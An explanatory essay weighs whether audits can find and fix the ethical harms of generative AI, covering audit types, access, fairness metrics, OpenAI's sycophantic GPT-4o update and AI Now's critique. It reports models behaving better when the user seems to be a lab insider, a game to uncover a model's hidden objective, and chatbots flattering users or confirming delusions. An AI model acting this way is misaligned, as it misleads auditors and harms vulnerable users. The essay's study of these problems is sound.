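# Can Audits Catch and Fix the Ethical Problems of Generative AI? The Skeptics' Case and the Replies

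## What an AI audit is and what is asked of it

An AI audit is a structured examination of an AI system, or of the organization behind it, against stated claims, standards or expected harms. The auditor collects and weighs evidence, then reports the result to managers, customers, regulators or the public. Auditing has a long history in financial accounting and worker safety, but its use on AI is recent. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the field to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues.

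Many of the early procedures were for systems that do a single task, such as screening job applicants or ranking search results. Generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code on request, is harder to audit, and researchers disagree about how well it can be done. Some doubt that any audit can find every harm these systems cause, or lead to a fix once a harm is found. Others accept much of this but still want audits to be central to policy.

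In July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). But no standard exists for what a rigorous audit involves, according to Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) links growing calls for oversight to lawsuits over chatbots and to a break-in by OpenAI's autonomous agents at the AI company Hugging Face.

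### Audits and their neighbors

Definitions of an audit differ in strictness. Mökander and colleagues define it as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an entity's actions or properties, evaluating it and communicating the outcome. The entity can be a model, a company or a way of working. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, add that an audit must serve accountability, so that somebody can act on its findings. They therefore exclude studies of fairness in the abstract and of invented models with no real product behind them. They consider auditors independent if they are separate from the engineers who made the system, even if both work for the same company.

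The California laws use a narrower definition. They cover assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, Xinhua reported. That is a compliance audit, in which the auditor measures conduct against fixed rules. In a risk audit, the auditor starts with an open question about how a system works and what could go wrong with it.

In most audits, the auditor compares a system with a stated expectation, and the result holds only for that expectation. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups, using a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Even if the figure was right, it had no bearing on the legal actions over how the company had collected its pictures of faces.

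People often say "audit" when they mean something narrower or different, such as an evaluation, which is a single test or measurement. A researcher who asks a chatbot 1,000 medical questions and counts the wrong answers has evaluated it. An auditor would also check how the researcher chose the questions, compare the error rate with what the company had promised, and report whether the company kept its promise. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming a specific claim, and proposes audits that combine verification with evaluation.

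Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or produce harmful output. A red team that gets a chatbot to write a convincing scam email has shown that this failure is possible, but not how often ordinary users would encounter it or whether the company had any procedure for catching it. Auditors can use both evaluations and red-teaming as evidence.

An impact assessment is mostly a forecast. DSIT's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques*, a guide from the British government's technology department, describes it as a way to anticipate effects on equality, human rights, data protection, the environment and other outcomes. Raji and colleagues point out that the organization responsible for the system usually carries out the assessment, and that its questions are more open-ended than those of most audits. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance?* (2023), audits usually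 come after a system is in use, though they can also form part of an impact assessment. The timing is less settled for generative AI, since several proposals also call for audits before release.

In certification, an independent body attests that a product, service, organization or person has met an objective standard. An audit report, by contrast, may simply list faults. Certification requires a standard that the product can pass or fail, and people haven't agreed on one for much of what worries them about generative AI.

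### Who audits, and how much they can see

*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on auditing in the European Union, sorts audits by the auditor's contractual relationship with the developer. In a first-party audit, the developer examines itself, as when a company's own ethics team tests a chatbot before launch. In a second-party audit, a contractor examines the developer, as when the consultancy ORCAA audited HireVue, a maker of hiring software. In a third-party audit, the auditor has no contract with the developer.

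Gender Shades is a well-known third-party audit of facial recognition software by the Algorithmic Justice League. Raji and colleagues credit it with exposing a gap in official testing. The US standards agency NIST regularly tested such software but had not measured differences between demographic groups, so for years it missed that the software misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

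Not everyone uses these terms this way. In the convention that Raji and colleagues describe, a third party can be an ostensibly independent body that the company itself engages. Their example is Business for Social Responsibility, a nonprofit that Facebook engaged to assess the human rights effects of its entry into Myanmar. Under the contract rule, that was a second-party assessment. The yearly audit in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* is also second-party under that rule, because the developer retains the auditor and may pay it, although the Act uses the term "third party." A reader therefore can't tell from the phrase "independent third-party audit" whether the audited company hired the auditor.

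The other basic distinction concerns access. With black-box access an auditor sees only what goes into a system and what comes out. That is enough for some purposes. Suppose an auditor feeds applications from men and women into a hiring tool, and the tool shortlists 60% of the men and 42% of the women. The difference between the two averages, 18 percentage points, is the demographic parity gap, a common measure of unfairness:

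gap = | average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2 |

The auditor can estimate it without seeing the tool's internals. Goyal and colleagues simulated such audits on small classifiers, using 4 to 100 queries per estimate, and found that extra queries and computing power helped the auditor more than access to the internals did.

White-box access lets auditors inspect a model's internals, including the numerical weights it acquires in training and the activity in its hidden layers. It helped in an auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which players had to work out a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data succeeded, while a team that could only send queries did not. Grey-box access lies between this and query-only access and may include, for instance, the probabilities that a model assigns to possible words. Some writers extend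 "white-box" to cover a company's documents and staff, which matters when the question is how the company behaves rather than how its model computes.

### Why generative systems are harder to audit

The hiring tool in the example has one task and one kind of output, so an auditor knows what to measure. There is also a standard to compare the results with, though people can dispute it. Under the four-fifths rule, which American regulators use as a rule of thumb for employment discrimination, the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the rate for the most successful group. Here 42 divided by 60 is 70%, so the tool falls short.

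A chatbot has no selection rate to measure, and it will take almost any request, so a stereotype may appear in a bedtime story or in career advice. *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI* (Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar, 2024) concludes that the nearly limitless range of outputs makes it infeasible to protect against all risks in advance. Auditors can only test a sample of the outputs, and they have to guess where to look.

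Also, one company trains the model, and others adapt it for translation, programming or medical diagnosis. A sentence that is harmless in a short story may be dangerous as advice to a patient, so an auditor who examines the model alone cannot know all the settings in which its answers will matter. An auditor who examines only the finished product may be unable to see the training data. When harm does occur, it is unclear how much responsibility each company bears. This is the main reason Mökander and various co-authors propose separate but coordinated audits of the developer, the model and the application.

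An audit can also miss a problem by chance. Language models usually pick each next word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different replies. If a prompt leads to a harmful reply once in 1,000 tries, an auditor who sends it 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing the harm (0.999^100 ≈ 0.905). If users send it a million times, they will get about 1,000 harmful replies.

An audit of a generative system also goes out of date quickly, because developers adjust the model and the software around it, and users change their habits. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. Openly available models raise a more basic problem. People keep retraining them and uploading new versions, so it is hard to say which version an auditor should examine.

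Some systems even answer differently depending on who is asking. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave a model the same tasks but varied who the user was said to be. The effects were small on average, but the model tended to answer more cautiously when the user was described as an AI lab employee. An auditor who appears to be an insider may therefore see better behavior than a customer would. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations are also harder to audit, because a new test account has no history.

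Even with perfect sampling, auditors would have to decide what counts as a failure. People disagree about what hate speech and disinformation are. Fairness has several statistical definitions, and a system that satisfies one may have to violate another. Mökander and colleagues accept that this leaves auditors without a shared baseline.

### The ethical issues

The list of things that an auditor might look for is long. Mökander and colleagues take theirs from a 2021 paper by Weidinger and colleagues, which sorts the risks of language models into six areas:

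- discrimination, where a model repeats social stereotypes or contributes to unequal treatment;
- information hazards, where it leaks private information or infers sensitive facts about people;
- misinformation hazards, where it misleads users and wears down trust in shared information;
- malicious use, where people employ it for fraud, personalized scams and the like;
- human-computer interaction harms, where users overestimate a system that seems human and rely on it in unsafe ways;
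- automation and environmental harms, which Mökander and colleagues explain only by the computing power that models need and its environmental cost.

The harms are often concrete. In their 2024 chapter, Mökander and colleagues mention criminals who imitated the voices of distressed relatives to get money from families, and a video streamer whose likeness appeared in pornographic images without her consent.

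Two issues, copyright and data labor, fit poorly into the six areas. Developers train models on large collections of text and images, much of it the work of people who gave no permission, and models sometimes reproduce passages from it. The 2023 paper lists plagiarism and the misuse of copyrighted material among the challenges of language models but does not include them in the six areas. Data labor is the work of the people who label training examples, rate answers and screen out violent or sexual material, in many cases for low pay and through outside contractors.

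These issues require very different kinds of evidence. An auditor can look for stereotypes by querying the model. The training data would help most with copyright, while assessing environmental impact requires records of electricity and water use. The useful evidence about data labor comes from contracts and interviews with workers, and testing the model can't provide it.

### Three claims to keep apart

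Arguments about auditing often conflate the claims that audits cannot find every harm, that they cannot fix every harm, and that they should not be central to governing generative AI.

Hardly anyone disputes the first. Mökander and colleagues, who favor audits, raise it as an objection to their own proposal and accept it, partly because people legitimately disagree about what counts as harm.

The second claim is about what happens after an audit finds a problem. An auditor can report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice, but the developer has to change the chatbot, perhaps under pressure from a regulator, a court or the press. Birhane and colleagues found that only some AI audit studies led to the accountability the auditors wanted. A harm can therefore persist even when it is well documented, and better detection alone would not fix that.

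The third claim is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other two. "Not every harm" could mean nine harms in ten or one in ten, and the difference matters greatly for policy. Financial auditors miss frauds and food inspectors miss contaminated kitchens, yet few people conclude that governments should stop relying on them. Whether audits deserve a central place depends on how much they catch, how much of that leads to repairs, what they cost, and how well alternatives such as bans, liability in court or direct inspection by public agencies would work.

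To support the third claim, a skeptic needs a further premise, such as that the harms auditors miss are the most serious ones, that a clean report makes the public complacent, or that audits draw money and attention away from something better. Any of these could be true, but each needs its own evidence.

The defenders also have more to prove. Mökander and colleagues reply to the skeptics that the limits of auditing are no argument against its "complementary usefulness". That is right, but it takes much less to show that audits are useful than to show that they should be central. Raji and colleagues, who want more outside scrutiny of AI, think that a turn toward audits alone is unlikely to make anyone accountable. Anyone who wants to put audits at the center has to show that they find and help repair enough harm to justify relying on them more than on the other instruments.

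## The argument that harm arises in use, where tests do not look

Researchers usually test a chatbot by sending it prepared questions, each in a fresh session, and grading the replies. According to the measurement objection, such tests miss many harms because those harms depend on who is using the chatbot, for what purpose and at what time. If the objection is right, a much larger test of the same kind would miss the same harms.

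### Three assumptions about harm

Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, applies this argument to personalized systems, which adapt their replies to a user's earlier conversations and preferences. A personalized chatbot's tone, framing and assumptions vary from one user to the next. Cha finds that many audits nevertheless assume that harm can be defined apart from real interactions, that members of a demographic group experience it alike, and that it stays the same over time.

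She limits her argument to "experiential" harms, those that people can recognize and report as bad experiences. She also sets aside slurs, explicit stereotypes and open abuse, because most people agree these are harmful. Auditors can still look for them with prepared questions.

Some of the best evidence against the first assumption comes from comparing test sessions with real accounts. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to log in, paste in 13 prepared prompts and send back the replies. They also ran the same prompts on the models with no user history. When the prompt asked for company recommendations, Tesla appeared in 93% of the replies without a history and in 35% of those from real accounts. The researchers then simulated users by adding old conversations to the prompts. On 23% of 514 multiple-choice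 questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer with these conversations added that it had not given in ten ordinary runs.

However, a different recommendation is not itself a harm. The same researchers also found that when they gave the models a short description of an invented user, the recommendations varied about as much as those from real accounts, or more. Testers can therefore reproduce some of the variety of real use if their invented users resemble real ones.

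*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) came closer to measuring harm. The researchers collected answers to common questions about health and money from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and had another AI model grade the safety of each answer on a seven-point scale. The model graded the answers once with no information about the user and once with a profile of a particular person, written by health and finance professionals. Without a profile, the answers scored about 5, or "safe." For highly vulnerable people, who might combine debt, isolation and chronic illness, the same answers scored about 3, or "somewhat unsafe." The gap did not fully close when the researchers added up to five facts about the person to the question, as users might do themselves.

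The exact scores should be treated with caution because the researchers did not check the AI grader against human experts on a large scale. A grader that is given a person's troubles may also mark an answer down simply because the profile suggests danger. In *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026), four AI judges were no better at predicting whether real users had liked parts of a personalized research tool's output than a judge that always guessed the more common answer. Still, the drop for vulnerable people appeared with all three models and in both subjects. The experiment also gives defenders of testing an argument, since Kempermann and colleagues exposed the weakness of context-free tests by building a test that included context.

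Cha challenges the second assumption with an example in which two readers from the same demographic group see the same chatbot reply. The reply contains no obvious stereotype, and a conventional audit would probably pass it. One reader finds it harmless, but the other, who has had different experiences, finds it harmful. A further circumstance, such as a low income, can add to the harm. Suppose two students of the same ethnic background ask about universities, and the chatbot begins with scholarships for poor families. One may be glad of the advice, while the other may feel that the chatbot assumed she was poor because of her background.

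An auditor who compares group averages can easily miss this. Suppose two groups of people rate a chatbot's replies from 1 to 5. In one group, everyone's ratings are close to 4.6. In the other, nine people in ten give a 5 and one in ten gives a 1, so the average is again 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1). The auditor would report no gap between the groups.

Dividing users into smaller groups helps only up to a point, because there are soon too many groups to test. The profiles that Kempermann and colleagues used had 14 factors. If each factor had just three possible values, there would be 3^14, or about 4.8 million, kinds of people to test. Chatbots that guess a person's tastes from signs of identity may add to the problem. Cha cites an experiment in which GPT was more likely to recommend *Black Panther* to users whose names suggested that they were Black, and *Little Women* to users with women's names.

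Cha argues that the third assumption fails because people change along with the systems they use. A user may at first enjoy a chatbot's suggestions of dishes from their own culture, then learn more about stereotyping and find the suggestions reductive. An auditor who asked in the first month would have recorded that the user was satisfied. Cha also cites psychological studies in which a person's situation, temperament and knowledge of history affected what they perceived as harmful or racist.

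Her paper is an argument and contains no measurements of its own. It makes a good case that such harms can occur, but gives no idea of how common they are, or how serious compared with the harms that ordinary audits find. A policymaker deciding how far to rely on audits would need to know both. Cha acknowledges that if users in the same group can legitimately disagree about a reply, and can change their minds later, it is hard to say what standard a developer has to meet.

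### Scores and the concepts behind them

Even with the right users in the right setting, an auditor can measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the degree to which a metric measures the concept its makers say it measures. The idea comes from psychological testing, where researchers needed it for traits such as personality that nobody can observe directly. *Position* (2025) treats the evaluation of generative AI as a problem of social science measurement and divides the work into four levels: a broad concept, a precise definition, an instrument to apply that definition, and the individual measurements. Researchers can make a mistake at any of these levels.

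A simple benchmark for truthfulness, for example, might consist of factual questions, scored by the share of replies that match an answer key. But people also expect somebody they call truthful to admit doubt, point out false premises and avoid flattery. A chatbot could match the whole key, perhaps because the questions were in its training data, and still assure a user that a hopeless business plan is brilliant.

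Toxicity scores often come from a classifier, a program trained on human ratings to estimate how offensive a text is. A classifier that relies on particular words may penalize a history lesson that quotes a slur and pass a politely worded message telling a lonely teenager that nobody would miss her. Whether a message is toxic depends partly on who receives it, and a classifier can't take that into account if its only input is the text.

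Problems with construct validity are common. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, often for concepts such as "harmlessness." Only 53.4% of the papers gave evidence for the benchmark's construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The review covers published benchmarks, so the private tests of developers and auditors may be better or worse.

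Even careful definitions of fairness can conflict. Suppose a lender uses an AI tool to approve loans. In group A, 60 of 100 applicants would repay, and in group B, 30 of 100 would. In both groups, the tool approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who would not.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 of 60 | 24 of 30 |
| Approved, would not repay | 8 of 40 | 14 of 70 |
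| Total approved | 56 of 100 | 38 of 100 |
| Share of approved loans repaid | 48/56 = 86% | 24/38 = 63% |

The tool satisfies equalized odds, which requires the same approval rates in both groups among people who would repay and among people who would not. It violates demographic parity, because it approves 56% of one group and 38% of the other. It also violates predictive parity, which requires that approved loans be equally likely to be repaid in both groups. Let p be the share of a group who would repay, t the approval rate among them, and f the approval rate among everyone else. Then:

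share of approved loans repaid = p × t / (p × t + (1 − p) × f)

If t and f are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the tool never approves anyone who would default (f = 0). Even a perfect tool would violate demographic parity, since it would approve 60% of group A and 30% of group B. An auditor who calls a system fair has therefore chosen one definition of fairness over others, and cannot determine by more testing which definition is right.

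Berman and Cooper (2024), in *On the limits of evaluation*, argue that value judgments of this kind are present throughout the practice of evaluation. They draw on a 2022 review by Hutchinson and colleagues of how researchers evaluate machine learning models. According to the review, evaluators are committed to consequentialism, the view that only outcomes matter morally. They also assume that they can judge a model outside any particular setting and with little attention to its inputs, quantify its impacts, and compare different kinds of failure on one scale.

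*Troubling Taxonomies in GenAI Evaluation*, a longer paper by the same two researchers and colleagues (Berman, Cooper et al., 2024), shows how the last of these assumptions can fail. When a multilingual model performs badly in an Indigenous language, one remedy is to collect more data in that language. But some Australian Aboriginal and Māori communities prioritize managing their own cultural knowledge, including language data, over wider access to language technology. Collecting more data would raise the model's score but could take away the control these communities value more. The researchers think the decision calls for community leadership and that developers are poorly placed to make it.

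Berman and Cooper conclude that many of these problems are better understood as questions of governance than of evaluation. In the longer paper, they and their colleagues call for governments or the people affected to lead oversight and deliberate about how to balance different impacts. They leave the practical details open, and the monitoring they recommend would still require someone to choose what to measure. They also accept that evaluation tools can usefully inform governance. Their argument is therefore stronger against letting developers decide what an audit measures than against auditing itself.

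One reply is that researchers can improve their measurements. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (2025) argues that metrics should apply to real-world performance and that researchers should refine them over time, as other sciences have done. But it also says that current leaderboards, benchmarks and audits, even taken together, are not enough for generative AI.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

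In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks that the company ran on new versions before release:

- offline evaluations, which score the model on prepared sets of questions about mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and general usefulness;
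- safety evaluations, which mostly concern direct harm by malicious users but also include questions about suicide and health;
- spot checks, in which experienced staff spend time talking with the model and judge how it behaves;
- small A/B tests, in which some users receive the new version and the company looks at their ratings and usage.

For its most advanced models, OpenAI also used red teams and tested for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons.

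The offline evaluations of the update generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its employees had discussed the risk and its published rules for the model discouraged the behavior. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. The company weighed their impressions against the good results and decided to release the update.

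The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had combined badly. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause the problem.

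The episode can be read as support for the measurement objection. A flattering reply may contain nothing that a safety test would flag, and its effect depends on the reader. It may lead the founder of a doubtful business to lose some money, or a person with delusions to become detached from reality. The people in the A/B test approved of the replies, so their ratings did not reveal either danger.

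But the episode can also be read as a case in which people saw the problem and their colleagues overruled them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, describes a more specific warning than OpenAI did. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the new version off, and three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to OpenAI, nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The new version also did well commercially in the A/B test, where users were more likely to come back to it daily.

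Both readings are partly right. OpenAI could have tested for sycophancy, since its competitor Anthropic had developed a test in 2022 and OpenAI began adding its own after the rollback, but it had not made such a test a condition of release. However, the people who noticed something did so in conversation with the model, and the company gave good test results more weight than their judgment. It has since committed to blocking a release on qualitative evidence, even when the A/B tests look good.

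These were a developer's checks on its own product, so they are only indirect evidence about outside audits. An outside auditor who saw only the scores would probably have been reassured, but one who also examined how OpenAI made release decisions might have asked what happened when testers and metrics disagreed. Going back to the earlier version did not fully solve the problem. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was among those that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. In August, OpenAI released GPT-5, a less validating default model.

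### Looking for harm in use, and who bears the cost

Asking users about harm that arises in use may miss it, because users often like replies that are bad for them. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic replies increased participants' belief that they were right in a conflict by 2.1 points on the rating scale and reduced their willingness to repair it by 1.3 points. Participants still rated these replies more highly, trusted the system more and were more inclined to use it again.

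This is a problem for Cha's approach too. She wants people to report the harms they notice and dislike, but a user who enjoys being flattered has no reason to report it.

Monitoring after release can find some of these hidden harms. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a privacy-preserving tool to analyze 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They looked for conversations that might distort users' beliefs or value judgments, or lead users to act against their own values. The most common severe problem, a high potential for distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. In some conversations, Claude confirmed users' elaborate stories of persecution. In others, over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, it wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate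 or severe potential for harm than to conversations in general.

A standard set of single questions would be unlikely to reveal such patterns, so the study supports the claim that some harms arise in use. It also shows that researchers can count them, although the study mostly measured the potential for harm, since a single transcript rarely shows what a person did next. Monitoring also comes too late for the first people affected, and what it finds depends on what the company searches for. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in early 2025 OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for signs of psychological distress.

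Cha also worries about who would bear the burden of finding harms. She mainly criticizes the idea that a chatbot could learn what harms each user from that user's reactions. Chatbots tend to reflect the values of Western, educated and rich societies, so people with other outlooks have to correct more replies. They may also have to reveal more about themselves to get better ones. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the April episode, promised more personalization features to give users greater control over ChatGPT's behavior. If Cha is right, the people whom the default behavior suits least would have to adjust it more than other users.

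She extends the point about labor to systems that rely on individual users to report harm. It also applies to user-engaged audits, in which everyday users look for failures and report them. Such audits have uncovered problems that experts had overlooked, including stereotyped images of non-Western cultures. But participants may have to invent or read harmful material, and they usually send their reports to a developer who is free to ignore them. Paying people, as Wang and colleagues did ($12 an hour), addresses part of the unfairness, but it does not restore the privacy of someone who has to mention a disability or a debt to explain why a reply was harmful.

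An audit of a particular application can avoid some of these problems. The auditor of a debt-advice chatbot knows roughly who will use it and can write test cases to match. Kempermann and colleagues paid professionals to invent client profiles, so no vulnerable client had to disclose anything. But outsiders then have to imagine what would harm clients, which is close to the practice Cha criticizes. Such cases are also harder to write for a general chatbot, because people bring it every kind of problem.

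Monitoring requires no extra work from users. It reduces the privacy of everyone whose conversations the software analyzes, rather than mainly that of the people who are harmed. But the company, or researchers working with it, decides what counts as harm, and Cha wants users to have a say in that.

Cha proposes letting people flag a harmful reply during a conversation and, if they wish, explain what was wrong with it. They could also adopt, change or reject descriptions of harm written by people with similar experiences. Each person would then have less to explain, though somebody would still have to write the first descriptions. Participation would be voluntary, and safety would not depend on it. Cha concedes that companies could ignore the reports and that people could misuse the system.

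Auditors can also hand some of the work to AI agents, as in the workflow that Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) designed in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*. The agents suggest prompts, flag possible failures and draft reports, and a person accepts, changes or rejects their output. An agent groups the finished reports without human help. Only people read the replies and decide how to continue the conversation, and only AI practitioners decide which findings matter.

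The researchers tested the system with 71 students, most of whom had never done red-teaming. Each student spent 12 minutes looking for failures in a shopping chatbot with the agents' help and 12 minutes without it. The average share of prompts that produced a failure rose from 4.0% without help to 14.2% with it. Students also tried a wider range of tactics with help, although 35 of them found no failures in either session.

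The agents did more of the judging than the design intended. When the detection agent flagged a problem, the students recorded the same type of failure 96% of the time, and they submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged. One student admitted spending little time thinking about the AI-assisted reports. Yet everyday users are valuable as auditors largely because they can judge a reply in context. The agents and the shopping chatbot also ran on models from the same Gemini family, so they may have shared blind spots.

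It is also uncertain whether the students found more failures, because the success rate depended on their own verdicts, which the agents may have influenced. They rated 43% of exchanges as high or critical in severity with the agents' help, and 14% without it. Park and colleagues suggest that experts could settle this by judging the conversations without knowing which ones involved the agents. The students worked mainly with single prompts and replies, so the trial could not show whether the agents help people find harms that build up over a long conversation.

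## The argument that audits leave business models and power untouched

According to the structural objection, auditors examine AI systems, but much of the harm comes from the business models, labor, resources and power behind them, which better tests would not change. Suppose OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for sycophancy and caught the problem before release. The company would still have gained from people returning to ChatGPT every day, and so had a reason to make the next model pleasing.

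### Whether a perfect system would be just

The AI Now Institute, an American research organization critical of the power of large technology companies, sets out the structural objection at length in *Algorithmic Accountability* (2023). The report quotes a question from *CounterFAccTual*, a 2022 paper by Ben Gansky and Sean McDonald that criticized research on fair and accountable algorithms: "even if a system executes its task perfectly, would it be just?" Gansky and McDonald argued that such research can keep people from asking this question and draw moral energy away from more fundamental reforms.

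If a phone company replaces 500 call-center workers with a chatbot, an auditor might find that the chatbot answers correctly, politely, and equally well for customers of every background, and pass it. That result doesn't show whether the company should have dismissed the workers, or whether it was fair to train the chatbot on recordings of their calls.

Data & Society, a nonprofit research institute, draws a similar distinction in its *Response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration’s Request for Comment* (2023), which it submitted to a US government consultation. It expects audits to remain a largely technical exercise and thinks impact assessments are far better suited to helping a community judge whether a system is desirable or just.

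This depends partly on how broadly one defines an audit. An auditor with a broad enough assignment could count the lost jobs and find out where the recordings came from. But somebody would still have to decide whether the phone company had treated its workers fairly, and an auditor has no special authority to do that. Even Mökander and colleagues, who defend audits, accept that audits have limits in dealing with the harms of automation.

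### AI Now's case against relying on audits

When the AI Now Institute wrote its report, the European Union's Digital Services Act, several bills in the US Congress and a voluntary framework from NIST all called for audits, impact assessments or access to company data. The institute credits outside audits such as Gender Shades with energizing campaigns against AI harms, and it wants legal protection for researchers who collect data from platforms that refuse to share it. But it objects to making audits the main way to hold companies to account.

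One reason is that a law requiring an audit makes a company inspect, document or disclose something, but does not in itself forbid anything. The company can pay for the audit and carry on as before. The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires audits for systemic risks to fundamental rights. AI Now thinks that such a broad standard lets auditors concentrate on the issues that least threaten their own interests. The consultancy Deloitte had already proposed using its own methods because the law did not specify any.

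Cathy O'Neil, who founded one of the first algorithmic auditing firms, has said she would never audit Facebook. According to the AI Now Institute's summary of her 2021 Bloomberg column, *Facebook's Algorithms Are Too Big to Fix*, she considered the company's harms too diffuse, systemic and intractable for any simple audit template. A general-purpose chatbot presents much the same difficulty. But O'Neil did not give up auditing, and her refusal is a stronger argument against a single audit of a whole platform than against an audit of one product with one use.

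AI Now also cites *The Audit Society* (1997), in which the British accounting scholar Michael Power describes how auditing spread from company accounts to hospitals, universities and other public services. Power argues that auditors often check an organization's own system of controls rather than the quality of its work. The organization learns to produce records that an auditor can verify, and the audit becomes a ritual that reassures people without improving much. When a scandal exposes a failed audit, people usually respond by demanding more auditing.

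An AI developer could similarly keep a full register of risks, each one signed, and still release the product it would have released anyway. According to AI Now, many critics dismissed an assessment of Facebook's role in Myanmar as superficial "ethics washing." But Power was describing a tendency, and one can check for it by seeing whether companies change anything after an audit.

AI Now also objects that auditors treat harm as a flaw in a system that engineers can remove. Suppose a city has sent most of its police patrols to poor neighborhoods for years, and a company trains a program on the arrest records to predict crime. The program will send officers back to the same places. An auditor may find that it is less accurate for one group, and the company may respond by collecting more data, but the new data will come from the same patrols. People also tend to defer to a program's output,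 and AI Now warns that managers can use this to escape responsibility for discriminatory decisions.

Reformers have tried to widen audits to cover such circumstances. In 2022 NIST recognized human and systemic bias alongside technical bias, and its 2023 framework recommends considering a system's social setting and consulting the people with a stake in it. AI Now calls this a pivotal shift. But the framework is voluntary, and AI Now asks why developers would change a product in ways that conflict with their business goals. This is a strong argument against voluntary audits, but a weaker one against audits that the law requires and regulators can act on.

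Another objection concerns who does the auditing. Sarah Myers West, then managing director of the AI Now Institute, told Fast Company in 2023 that audits leave under-resourced third parties to police multibillion-dollar companies, which she called "a fairly weak foundation." Companies can also shut investigators out, as Meta did in August 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising on Facebook. Like Cha, AI Now worries about asking the communities that suffer the harm to help find it, and adds that people may mistake this participation for democratic control.

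The audit laws of 2026 partly address this complaint. Illinois requires the developer to hire an auditor, so the work no longer falls on volunteers and academics. But the auditor may then depend on the developer for income.

AI Now's report also describes how the industry shaped the field. Microsoft, Google, Meta, IBM and others publicized their own auditing tools and ethics programs, some of which did not last. Twitter lost its ethics team after Elon Musk bought the company, and Microsoft laid off its entire AI ethics and society team in March 2023. At a congressional hearing in 2022, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, said it was too early for prescriptive regulation and supported voluntary frameworks like NIST's.

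Wheeler (2026) writes in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that President Trump's recent accord with AI companies leaves them free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that AI companies agreed in December to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. If the companies also decide what those auditors examine, AI Now's criticism will apply here too.

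AI Now concludes that audits displace remedies that would require more fundamental changes. It sees more promise in governance audits, in which a company has to document how it designs, manages and oversees its algorithms. These could reveal the company's incentives, especially if the public can read the results. The objection therefore applies more strongly to technical audits of a model or product than to audits of the organization.

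### The institute's position in 2026

AI Now has since put much of its effort into other issues. In May 2025 it testified against a ten-year ban on state enforcement of AI laws, according to the announcements listed with the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). Later that year it commented on the court's remedy in the US government's case against Google and held an event on using policy to stop data center expansion.

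In November 2026 the AI Now Institute opposed a bill in Congress, calling it a "backdoor bailout" of the AI industry in its *AI Now Statement on the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026). According to the institute, the bill would override the few powers that local, state and Tribal authorities have over large technology companies, and would speed up data center construction in exchange for token protections for electricity customers. The institute also wrote approvingly of newly elected representatives who want moratoria on data centers.

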